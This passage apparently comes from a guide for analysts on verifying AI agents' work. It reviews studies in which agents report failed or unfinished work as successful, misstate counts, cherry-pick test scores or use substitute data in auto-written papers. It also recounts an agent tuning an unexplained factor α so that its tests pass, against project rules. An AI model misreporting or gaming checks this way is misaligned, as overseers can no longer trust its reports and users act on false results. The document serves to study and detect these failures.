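| 392 patients remained | 400 remained | Contradicted |
| Excluded 20 withdrawn patients | The row count falls from 400 to 380 | Supported |
| Ran a second calculation | The trace is complete and contains no second calculation | Contradicted |
| Table 2 is correct | The only check that ran was a row count | Not supported |

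The table may well be right, since the agent did most of what it reported.

The records contradict a claim if they show that something else happened. They fail to support it if they don't settle whether it is true. If the software had cut off part of the trace, the claim about the second calculation would change from "contradicted" to "not supported", because the agent might have run the calculation in the missing part.

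Neither verdict proves that the agent meant to deceive anyone. It may have misread some output or lost track of what it had done. SaaStr accused Replit's agent of trying to conceal its deletion, but a false statement about recovering the data isn't enough to prove intent, and a confession wouldn't be either.

### How sound work gets a false report

Because a model writes the closing report, a number in it can be wrong even when the trace shows the right one. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that correctly added four to-do files to a folder of six but reported that the total had gone from 6 to 14.

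Agents also report failed attempts as successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) describes a simulated employee who could view an admin panel and asked for permission to edit it. The agent tried to grant the permission but got an error because the employee already had the lower level of access. It then told him it had updated his access, although nothing in the records had changed.

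Sometimes a check passes but establishes less than the agent claims. In Yang and colleagues' study, one agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a mock-up in place of the program it belonged to. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

Work can be unfinished even when its pass rate is very high. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), which has coding agents build games, average pass rates on the first level of checks ranged from 97.7% to 99.6%, but the agents met every requirement on only 14.9% to 55.3% of tasks. The best result, 26 of 47 tasks, came from GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

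### A study of 339 disputed claims

The most detailed evidence on false reports comes from coding sessions. Yang and colleagues searched SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, for cases where a user challenged a claim about the agent's work and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They found 395 such claims. For 56 of them, the records were too limited to establish what had happened. Two authors sorted the other 339 into four categories and eleven subtypes, with fairly good agreement (an average kappa of 0.757).

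The examples in the next table are invented equivalents from the blood-pressure analysis.

| Category | Subtype | Claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misreported observations (45) | Wrong quantity | 11 | "392 patients remained", when 400 did |
| | Wrong action | 13 | "I excluded the withdrawn patients", when the script never called that function |
| | Wrong check result | 21 | "There were no warnings", when the agent had hidden them |
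| Misattributed evidence (28) | Wrong source | 3 | Citing the trial protocol for a definition taken from a column heading |
| | Wrong object | 13 | Citing a check of Table 1 as a check of Table 2 |
| | Wrong version | 12 | Citing a check that ran before the last correction |
| Overstated success (235) | Incomplete work | 110 | "All tables are up to date", when one has the old means |
| | Unhandled condition | 71 | "The script reports missing readings", when it does so only for visit 3 |
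| | Intermediate result as proof | 56 | "The means are correct", because the script ran |
| Faulty explanations (42) | Unsupported cause | 25 | "The mean was off because of the duplicates", when the agent hadn't tested that |
| | Incorrect rule | 17 | "Merging tables in pandas removes duplicates" |

The counts add up to more than 339 because some claims fit more than one group. Overstated success accounts for 69.3% of the claims.

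Agents made many of these claims after doing real work. In one session, the agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted to update hadn't changed. Another agent filtered a code checker's output to a line giving the number of files checked, then reported "All clean". That line can appear even when the checker finds errors, and a later run found an error.

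An agent raised a search service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the findings. But the search page set its own limit of 100, which overrode the new default. In a data analysis, an analyst who trusted such a message would treat the first 100 records as the complete data.

Resolving a disputed claim took a median of three further user turns and 5.57 minutes. A few long cases raised the averages to 4.3 turns and 12.71 minutes. The time covers the agent's responses and tool calls but not the gaps before the user's next message, so it leaves out most of the user's reading and thinking. Some of it was spent completing unfinished work. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages about these problems, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. GPT-5.6 Luna labeled the messages, and the researchers reviewed its labels.

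The study began with claims that a user had noticed and an agent had conceded, so these proportions may not hold for errors that nobody spotted. To measure how common false or unsupported claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 435 work reports. One author compared each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) had at least one contradicted or unsupported claim, and 100 of those had two or more.

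A miscounted total is enough to put a report in this group, so 37% is not the share of the work that was wrong. The researchers counted a claim as unsupported only if it conflicted with the records or went beyond them in some identifiable way, and a missing test alone didn't meet that standard.

### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the trace. It splits the report into checkable claims and searches the records from before the report for evidence on each one. It uses the four categories to decide what to look for, such as whether a test ran on the version the agent delivered. For each claim, it returns a verdict, the relevant excerpts and a reason. It is not given the later conversation, where a user might have exposed the error.

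For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and traces and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, meaning claims that are false or unsupported. The test covered 2,356 claims in 409 reports. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages:

| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 of 484 (87.0%) | 289 of 484 (59.7%) |
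| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 42 of 1,872 (2.2%) | 78 of 1,872 (4.2%) |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 combines two kinds of accuracy. For unfaithful claims, precision is the share of flagged claims that really are unfaithful, and recall is the share of unfaithful claims that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FaithDetector has a precision of 90.93% and a recall of 86.98% on unfaithful claims, for an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 on faithful claims is 97.21%. Macro-F1 averages the two scores, so each class counts equally even though about four in five claims are faithful. A detector that never flagged anything would classify about 79% of claims correctly, but its macro-F1 would be only about 44%.

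FaithDetector missed 63 unfaithful claims, about one in every 30 that it let through. Some of its false alarms came from requiring too much evidence. In one report, the agent claimed that installing a project's packages had created a file recording their versions. Installation normally creates this file, and the trace showed that the installation had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had confirmed that the file existed. FaithDetector did catch errors that the simple request missed. For example, one agent claimed to have built a list with infinite scrolling, but the code used a "Load more" button.

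The test left out claims that the annotators couldn't settle, so performance on ordinary reports may be worse. The researchers also acknowledge that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's output. Since the two methods differ in several ways, we can't attribute the 13-point advantage to the four categories alone.

All of this evidence comes from developers working in public repositories. A trace can show whether a pull request contains a particular change, but it often can't show whether a statistical definition is right. Reports on data analyses may therefore contain more claims that can't be settled by checking the trace.

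### When agents claim success after failing

Instead of checking every claim, some studies compare only the claim of completion with the outcome. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, did this for 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service. The benchmark compares the final records with the required ones, and Advani classified the agent's last message in the 1,730 runs that failed:

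| Service | Runs | Failed | Claimed success, share of failures | Admitted failure or handed over, share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% |

The remaining messages were ambiguous. False success reports made up 36% of all failures but only about 6% of all runs, because most runs succeeded.

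The runs came from eight models: GPT-5.2, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failed runs, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. In those runs, Qwen3-Max-Thinking's written reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked rather than check that it had.

False reports may have been so rare in the telecom tasks because the simulated customer could also check and change the phone's settings. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since the tasks differ in other ways too.

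Advani found a higher rate among older coding agents in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. The agents, built on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, recorded "success" or "fail" in a database field when they finished. They recorded "success" in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%). This count excludes two agent designs that always write "success" and runs that stopped without a status.

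In another small test, no agent admitted failure. A developer gave browser agents built on Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b four tasks, such as logging in to a website or deleting items until one was left, and ran each model 20 times on each task. A separate program checked the final page against a condition that the developer had set in advance and hidden from the agent. Of the 160 runs, five reached the step limit without a conclusion. The other 155 all ended with a claim of success, but only 64 had succeeded and 91 had failed, so the claim gave no indication of whether a run had succeeded.

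The results depended heavily on the task. Neither model failed the login task, but both failed at least 18 of 20 runs on two other tasks. When the developer deliberately ended the login session halfway through, Mistral Small reported failure in 18 of 20 runs, probably because the return of the login page was obvious. The developer wrote, ran and checked the test alone, and nobody has repeated it.

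In 34 of 89 separate runs of the login task, Llama-3.3-70B logged in, correctly treated the "Logout" link as a sign of success, and then clicked the link, which logged it out. It then cited the "Login" link that reappeared as proof that the login had worked. Having an agent check the end state is therefore not enough if the agent also chooses what counts as success.

### Microsoft's ThinkingBox

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a test environment that evaluates agents by the records they leave. In its opening example, a hotel guest asks for a quiet room. The agent says it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

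ThinkingBox has 507 such business workflows, covering shopping, travel, car insurance and two kinds of internal support. Each run starts from the same records in a separate session, and a simulated user supplies details when the agent asks for them. The software then compares a hash of the final records with a hash of the required ones. In the quiet-room task, a match shows that the booking and the support ticket are both right and that nothing else has changed. The order of the agent's steps doesn't matter. In a few tasks, a language model also answers a narrow question about the agent's final message, such as whether it explained that the hotel couldn't guarantee the room.

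Microsoft first published results for 12 models. Li and colleagues later expanded the comparison to 18 and ran every workflow 20 times per model. The 18 models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.2, o3-pro, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok-4.3 and nine open-weight models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi, Mistral and MiniMax families. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 66.50% of runs, but it completed only 47.53% of the workflows in all 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra completed 58.31% of runs.

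On average, 79.9% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet requirement or an unsuccessful search from which the agent didn't recover. Some of those agents carried on as if the action had worked, as in the admin panel case. ThinkingBox shows that many agents fail in ways a well-written final message could hide, but it can't show how often failed agents claim success, because its categories don't separate false reports from other failures.

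### Research papers as closing reports

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two automated research systems that plan experiments, run them and write up the results as papers. Both systems used their default models, except that The AI Scientist v2 used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code.

Researchers asked two AI systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, to develop a program that classifies sequences of symbols according to a hidden rule. They had deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so an honestly measured accuracy could hardly exceed 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of 20 runs and 97.48% in another. It had used only part of the data provided or generated its own, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same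 in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper.

Nihar Shah later told a conference that the systems had fabricated results, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. The preprint supports the narrower claim that the systems presented real results on substitute data as results on the original data, which is seriously misleading but different from inventing a number. The preprint also reports no evidence of deliberate misuse of metrics.

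A second experiment tested for selective reporting. A test set is for a single final evaluation, so nobody should use it to decide which version of a program to report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on the training and validation data. They swapped the test results so that the worst candidate had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49.0% of 200 trials, compared with none when the test scores matched the ranking. Agent Laboratory chose it in 10.0% of trials, compared with 1.0% when the scores matched the ranking.

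Every number in the resulting paper could be correct, but the reported accuracy would probably be too high because the system had picked the winner by its test score. A reader can't see this in the paper. Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested on finding four kinds of flaw, including this one. Given only the paper, it was right 51.4% of the time, about the same as guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time, but it raised a false alarm on 30.0% of the sound projects. The researchers had planted some of the flaws.

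Developers of such systems don't claim that this output is ready to publish. According to NDTV, Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, told Science that the findings were worth taking seriously and that these tools come with warnings that they need human oversight.

### Asking for evidence claim by claim

The analyst should have the agent write its report as a list of claims, each with a pointer to the evidence:

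```
claim:        removed eight duplicate rows
evidence:     step 14, row count 408 before and 400 after
applies to:   patients.csv as released, final version of the script
not checked:  whether the two entries for each patient agree
```

The last line matters because overstated success was by far the largest category in Yang and colleagues' study. They recommend that agents report what a check established, under which conditions, and what remains unresolved. The agent that tested the plugin, for example, could have reported that the plugin started with the mock-up and that nobody had tried it in the real program.

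When the report points to step 14 of the trace, the analyst should open that step and read the original output, because output pasted into the report is also generated text. If the report claims a second calculation, the analyst should find the command, confirm that it finished and compare its result with the table.

The analyst also needs to check that the evidence comes from the final version. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from an older version of the program. In the blood-pressure analysis, a second calculation made before the duplicates were removed does not test the corrected means. Recording the hash of table2.csv with every check makes outdated checks easy to spot.

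Checking every claim equally closely would take too long. The analyst should focus on claims that determine whether to use the table, such as who is in it and whether anyone verified the means. The analyst can usually trust claims about routine side effects, such as the file created by a package installation. The analyst should also avoid rewarding vagueness, because an agent can avoid being contradicted by claiming almost nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest correcting the faulty part of a claim and keeping the part that the records support.

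### An end state fixed in advance

A report can pass this review and still leave out a problem, so the analyst also needs to inspect the result itself. The condition for success should be in writing before the run:

```
results/table2.csv   exists, one row per treatment arm
patients used        the 380 on the enrolment log who did not withdraw
visits.csv           same hash as before
patients.csv         same hash as before
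other files          no changes except scripts/table2.py
```

The success condition, like the analysis plan, is set before the result is known so that nobody can fit it to the result. It has to cover side effects as well as the expected change. *OpenApps* (2025), which tests agents that operate apps, gives the example of an agent that buys the right flight but also sends the credit card details to a third party. A check that looked only for the ticket would pass, so *OpenApps* compares the complete state of the apps with the target state.

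This condition works better for a hotel booking than for a data analysis, because Microsoft knows what the booking should contain, whereas the analyst doesn't know the mean changes in advance. The condition can show that the agent hasn't finished, but it can't prove that the means are right, so they still need an independent calculation or one of the other checks for wrong output.

The browser test and ThinkingBox both hid the success condition from the agent. An analyst shouldn't hide the requirements, because an agent that doesn't know the required column names may fail for that reason alone, as in Necula's first experiment. It matters more that the agent can't change the check or decide whether it has passed. The analyst can keep the checking script in a folder that the agent can't write to and run it after the agent has stopped.

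When an agent reports that it is done, this should be taken to mean only that the work is ready to be checked. The agent's own tests shouldn't be the deciding check, because they may repeat its misunderstanding of the task.

Asking another language model whether the work looks finished can also fail. Advani had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini judge tau2-bench runs, and scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. Confident closing messages misled the judges, and they tended to rate honest admissions of failure as worse than false claims of success.

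A simple statistical classifier trained on the wording of labelled runs scored about 0.83. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half of its alarms were false. It did much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse. It could help a company decide which of thousands of runs to inspect, but an analyst with one table has no labelled runs to train it on.

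FaithDetector's better results suggest that a model is more useful when it has to find evidence for each claim than when it gives a general verdict. But the two studies used different models and tasks, which could also explain the difference.

If a claim turns out to be false, the analyst should correct it wherever the agent saved it. The agent that miscounted the to-do files had also written the wrong total into the project's status file, where a later session could have relied on it.

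## Second opinions: human review, repeated runs and model reviewers

Looking up a claim in the trace works only for claims the agent made, and most checks on the numbers require the analyst to suspect a particular kind of error. Four general-purpose checks work without a specific suspicion: tests the agent runs on its own work, repeated runs of the analysis, review by another model, and review by a person.

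A second opinion adds more the more independent it is of the error, meaning that whatever caused the error doesn't also make the check miss it. The run that used 388 rows went wrong because the agent assumed that patients.csv has one row per patient. If the agent tests its own work under that assumption, it will expect 388 rows. A second run that joins the same files will probably produce 388 again. A human or model reviewer with the correct count of eligible patients, 380, will catch the error at once.

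| Check | What it usually shares with the original analysis |
| --- | --- |
| The agent's own tests | The model, the conversation, the files and the reading of the request |
| A repeated run | The model, the files and the wording of the request |
| The same model in a fresh session | The model and the work under review |
| A different model | The work under review and probably much of the training data |
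| A person | The work under review and, if the person reads it first, the agent's conclusion |

### The agent's own tests

The best evidence on self-testing comes from software. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build 73 software features, each in two to ten stages. At every stage, the agent received a written specification and extended its own earlier code. Hidden tests then checked the new behaviour, and the agent never learned the result.

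The agent's last self-test passed in 73.8% of stages. To check whether a passing self-test predicted correct code, the researchers examined the 161 stages where some agents' last self-test passed and others' failed. On average, the code passed the hidden tests in 52.9% of cases after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one. The pooled figures imply that the last self-test passed in about 77% of correct stages and about 70% of faulty ones. For Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest agent in the study, the hidden-test pass rate was almost the same after a passing self-test (68.6%) as after a failing one (68.1%).

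Tests fail in this way when the agent bases both the tests and the code on the same misreading. Suppose an agent takes "change" to mean a percentage and writes a test in which a fall from 150 to 135 mmHg must give −10. The test passes, although the analyst wanted −15 mmHg. In 239 stages of FeatureArc, the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, and no error carried over from the stage before, but the code was still wrong. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused the failure in 54.4% of these stages. One of the researchers examined 60 such cases, and in 34 of them the agent had received a specification that explicitly stated the expected behaviour.

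Agents also often dismissed their own failing tests without checking the cause. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent called the failure unrelated or pre-existing, but it had run the test on the starting code to check in only 23 of those 321. Some of these explanations may have been true. An analyst who gets such an explanation can ask the agent to run the test on the starting code, which should take a minute or two.

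Self-testing was weakest at catching errors in earlier work. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent did not notice the earlier error. It noticed in 50 stages and repaired the error in 34 of them, so noticing was the main difficulty. Three language models labelled these cases, and a person who independently labelled 60 of them agreed with the models on 56. When self-tests passed at the end of a stage that followed a failure, the code passed the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time.

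Checking only the latest piece of work has the same weakness. Of 273 runs that passed the hidden tests for the last stage, 69 failed the tests for the whole feature. An analyst who asks for a table, then a chart, then a summary should therefore check the table again at the end, even if the summary looks fine.

### Running the analysis again

Repeating a request takes very little effort and can reveal an error. If one run reports 380 patients and another reports 388, at least one is wrong, but agreement between runs is much harder to interpret.

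In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For most tasks, either all five of a model's runs passed the project's tests or none did. The third column shows the number of tasks on which a model delivered a patch (a set of code changes) in all five runs and every patch failed.

| Model | Runs that fixed the bug | Tasks with five wrong patches | Share of the model's failed runs |
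| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 7 of 50 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 4 of 50 | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 19 of 50 | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 33 of 50 | 80% |

A user who ran GPT-5 five times and took five finished patches as a good sign would have been wrong on 19 of 50 tasks.

Mehta describes a model's wrong patches for a task as "nearly identical", which is too strong. Their average similarity was between 0.36 and 0.67, depending on the model, on a scale where 1 means the same set of code tokens. Patches for different tasks averaged 0.05 to 0.10, but that is a weak baseline because patches for unrelated bugs would be expected to share little code. The wrong patches for the same task were still clearly similar, and the examples suggest that the model often misread the task in the same way each time.

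In one task, a Python library for astronomy silently converted a user's data to another type, and the right fix was to remove the conversion. In all five of its runs, Claude misread the task as keeping the conversion and adding a warning about it, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in all five of its runs, in about seven steps each.

Switching models doesn't guarantee an independent check either. No run of any model succeeded on eight of the 50 tasks, and on seven, at least three of the four models each delivered five wrong patches. But on 16 tasks only one model delivered five wrong patches, so a second model would have had some chance of exposing the error.

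These are bugs in large software projects, so the proportions may not hold for a table of means. The reasoning still applies, because five runs that all join visits.csv to the same faulty patients.csv share a source of error that more runs won't remove. A second run is more useful if it changes something the first relied on. For example, the analyst could have it start from the enrolment log's list of eligible patients instead of the withdrawal column in patients.csv.

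### Same conversation, fresh session or different model

The easiest way to get a review is to ask the agent to check its work in the same conversation. But that conversation contains the reasoning that led to the error, so one would expect a fresh session to do better and a different model to do better still. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this. According to the logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work (Python code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts) and planted five errors in each. Reviewers then looked for the 150 errors, reviewing each piece up to three times per condition.

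| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude, same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Claude, second review in the same conversation | 22.7% | 21.0% |
| Claude, fresh session, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.4, work and original request | 38.4% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4, work only | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, work and original request | 20.0% | 35.1% |

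In *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026), reviewing work in a fresh session instead of the original conversation produced fewer false alarms but caught no more errors. Both kinds of review found about 1.4 of the five planted errors on average. Reviews in the original conversation also reported an average of 4.2 problems per piece of work that matched no planted error, compared with 3.1 in a fresh session. Some of these may be genuine defects that nobody planted, so the false-alarm figures are upper estimates.

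Only the second review in the same conversation differed significantly from the fresh session on a score that combines both columns, and it did worse. Asking the agent "are you sure?" again is therefore a poor use of a review. GPT-5.4's higher detection rate may be due as much to its being a stronger reviewer as to its being a different model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did worse than Claude did when reviewing its own work.

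Pairs of reviews give some evidence that using a different model helps. One fresh Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two fresh Claude reviews. But two GPT-5.4 reviews came close to the mixed pair, and that difference could easily be chance. Two fresh Claude sessions shared about 52% of their findings, while Claude and GPT-5.4 shared about 46%, so using a different model made the reviews only slightly more independent.

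The study has serious weaknesses. It has one author and no peer review, all the material is in Korean, and none of it is a data analysis. An automatic program matched findings to errors, and could credit a reviewer for naming the right line without identifying what was wrong with it. The Claude sessions also left no raw output, only files that another session wrote. In one run of the same-conversation reviews, 92% of the findings appeared word for word in the script that created those files, so Song couldn't confirm that a review had produced them and dropped the run. A fresh session would have been significantly better than a single review in the same conversation if that run had been included (p = 0.043), but without it the difference could be chance (p = 0.26). Anyone who relies on model reviews should keep the raw output.

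### How much model reviewers catch, and how often they cry wolf

Detection rates vary greatly between reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a benchmark from November 2026, planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. The strongest systems, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with structured instructions, found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors. Two open-weight models built for reviewing machine-learning papers found less than 3% of the errors overall, even in their own field. A product labelled an AI reviewer may therefore catch almost no errors.

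Reviewing a table is a different task from reviewing a paper, and a model did it poorly in an older test. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes asking a model to check a table of facts from published sources after researchers had put errors into it. The model flagged only one of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed a swap of two columns and a swap of rows, which together put wrong data in 40 cells, and it cited invented page numbers as evidence that those cells were correct. Newer models would probably do better, but the invented page numbers are a reason to open any page a model cites.

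Model reviewers can be very good at comparing a description with the code behind it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged reviews of published papers. The study describes a manuscript that reported 1,000 random repetitions of a validation procedure. An AI reviewer read the Python code and found that it ran 68 fixed splits, one for each brain region. A human reviewer could also have found the discrepancy, but only by reading the code.

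The main drawback of model reviewers is false alarms. *scicode-lint* (2026) uses a language model to look for methodological mistakes in scientific code. On code from published papers, 67% of its findings about reproducibility were right, but only 11% of those about model training were. Of its "critical" findings, such as test data leaking into training data, 24% were right. These figures are approximate because another language model classified the findings as right or wrong.

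Some false alarms follow a pattern. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorts the reasons models give for rejecting correct code, which include unstated requirements, extreme cases outside the request, and unsupported claims of runtime errors. In Song's study, different models also tended to report unfamiliar features as non-existent. Reviewers' severity labels did little to distinguish real findings from false ones, because the outside models marked 70.0% of their matched findings and 54.7% of the others as major or critical.

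Reviewers can also make the kind of mistake they are looking for. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an AI-assisted audit whose organisers declared a paper's result wrong, then withdrew the claim because the audit had compared runtimes in different units.

The analyst should confirm a finding before passing it to the agent, since agents often change things that aren't broken. Mehta gave each of the four models reports of bugs that someone had already repaired. The code needed no changes, but every model edited it in 60% to 90% of its runs. The analyst can run the uniqueness check to confirm that duplicates are inflating the blood-pressure table. If a reviewer's finding doesn't come with a concrete check like this, a reasonable first step is to ask for one.

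Adding reviewers of the same kind helps less than one might hope. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges whose errors coincided so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

### How much people catch

People read analyses differently from models and may know things about the data that appear in no file, but they also miss many errors. The most careful measurements of human review are old and concern spreadsheets that people had built. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes Panko's 1999 experiment, in which participants inspected a spreadsheet alone and then met in teams of three. The next table adds results from other experiments reported by Panko and others.

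| Task | One person | Three people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spreadsheet inspection, Panko 1999 | 63% of errors | 83% |
| Spreadsheet inspection, Galletta and colleagues 1993 | 56% | |
| Software inspection, Johnson and Tjahjono 1997 | 23% | 44% |

The 63% was achieved under favourable conditions. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), the spreadsheet had only about 20 different formulas, and the students spent around 45 minutes on them. They missed more errors in longer formulas. A later review, *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), estimates that one person inspecting program code would catch only 20% to 40% of errors. An agent's analysis script is probably closer to program code than to a small spreadsheet.

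Experience with spreadsheets made no difference in the 1993 study, and accountants did only slightly better than business students. Panko also found no evidence that "eyeballing" a spreadsheet (looking it over to see whether it seems reasonable) substantially reduces errors or even catches the serious ones. Wu's figure of about 70% for a person reading the output leaves out failures that nobody found, so it isn't a detection rate.

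Groups of three did better mainly because their members had noticed different errors on their own. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined the results of students who had worked separately and estimated that groups of three would have corrected 81% of the errors, close to the 83% corrected by groups that met. So if several people review an analysis, they should work separately before they compare notes. Both rates are below the roughly 95% that three reviewers who each found 63% would reach together if their misses were fully independent, so people share blind spots too.

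Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, reported in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, in which 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce published social-science results and find errors in the code. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal human oversight. The human-only and AI-assisted teams reproduced similar shares of the results (94% and 91%).

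A working paper on the trial, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), reports that human-only teams found significantly more major errors than AI-assisted or AI-led teams. AI-assisted teams found 0.4 more per team than AI-led ones. The AI-led teams had particular trouble with code that ran but rested on a flawed idea, according to *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026). The working paper dates from January 2025, so the teams used much weaker models than today's. The analyses they reviewed were also produced by people. The trial is still a warning that giving a reviewer an AI assistant doesn't automatically improve the review.

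### Deferring to the machine

One possible reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer. Panko describes an experiment by Galletta and colleagues in which students who wrote with a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than those without one, because they often accepted its wrong suggestions. The Brodeur trial doesn't show whether something similar happened to the assisted teams, who may instead have spent time on prompts that they would otherwise have spent reading code.

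Reviewers are especially likely to accept a wrong answer that matches what they already think. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites a study in which people gave more weight to inaccurate AI estimates when the estimates agreed with their own initial mistakes. An analyst who expects the treatment to lower blood pressure by about 10 mmHg will find an incorrect estimate of −10.5 mmHg believable. The human review is then much less independent, even though the reviewer didn't produce the estimate.

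Checking grammar and making numerical estimates differ from reviewing analysis code, so neither result measures how often a reviewer would approve a faulty table. But both suggest that a reviewer should form a view before seeing the agent's answer.

### A physicist and 57 sessions

An expert reviewer can help even when the tests are already good. In the case study *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) supervised Claude Code over 12 working days and 57 sessions while it wrote a program that predicts how galaxies cluster. Before it wrote any code, the agent had tests based on reference answers from an established program, CLASS-PT. Nguyen recorded 15 problems. The agent solved ten by itself, two more went faster because he noticed that a number was the wrong size, and three needed his judgement.

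The most serious problem was a design that couldn't work. Galaxies' own motion distorts their apparent positions along the line of sight, so one correction in the calculation has to depend on direction. The agent had chosen a structure that didn't allow this. It adjusted coefficients for 33 sessions, but each fix improved one result and worsened another, with errors between 8% and 86%. When Nguyen asked it to reconsider the whole structure, it reaffirmed its design. After he named the missing physics and proposed a new structure, the agent rebuilt the calculation in one session, and the errors fell to about 1–2%.

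He then caught an error that the tests had missed. Two of the nine results were still slightly off, so the agent multiplied one term by a new number, α, and tried values between 0 and 1. Setting α to 0.27 brought every result within 1% of the reference, and the agent saved the change. The project's written rules banned "fudge factors", but the agent treated α as an ordinary parameter.

Nguyen asked what α, the tuned number in the agent's patch, stood for in the theory, or whether it came from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that it was in neither. Setting α to 0 pushed errors in other results above 1%, which showed that α was compensating for a defect elsewhere. The fix for that defect took three lines, needed no tuned number and replaced the patch 50 minutes after the agent had introduced it.

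In the blood-pressure example, an agent aiming for a trusted mean of −10.0 might similarly get −10.5 because of the duplicates, then multiply by a "calibration factor" of 0.95. The table would then match the trusted figure, but the duplicates would still be there, and a reviewer who asked what 0.95 represents would get no good answer.

Only the patch evaded the tests, although Nguyen says all three problems did. The tests were failing throughout the 33 sessions, but the failures didn't reveal the cause. Nguyen's question and the test at zero caught α. He reports that testing at several sets of cosmological parameters did not, though he considers it an important safeguard.

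This account covers one project with one supervisor, who wrote it himself. He relied partly on memory for who proposed each fix, because the session transcripts no longer existed when he wrote it. He also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, so the study can't show how often his own judgement would have been wrong. Even so, reviewers can easily copy his practice of asking where a constant in a script came from and seeing what happens without it.

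### What to give a human reviewer

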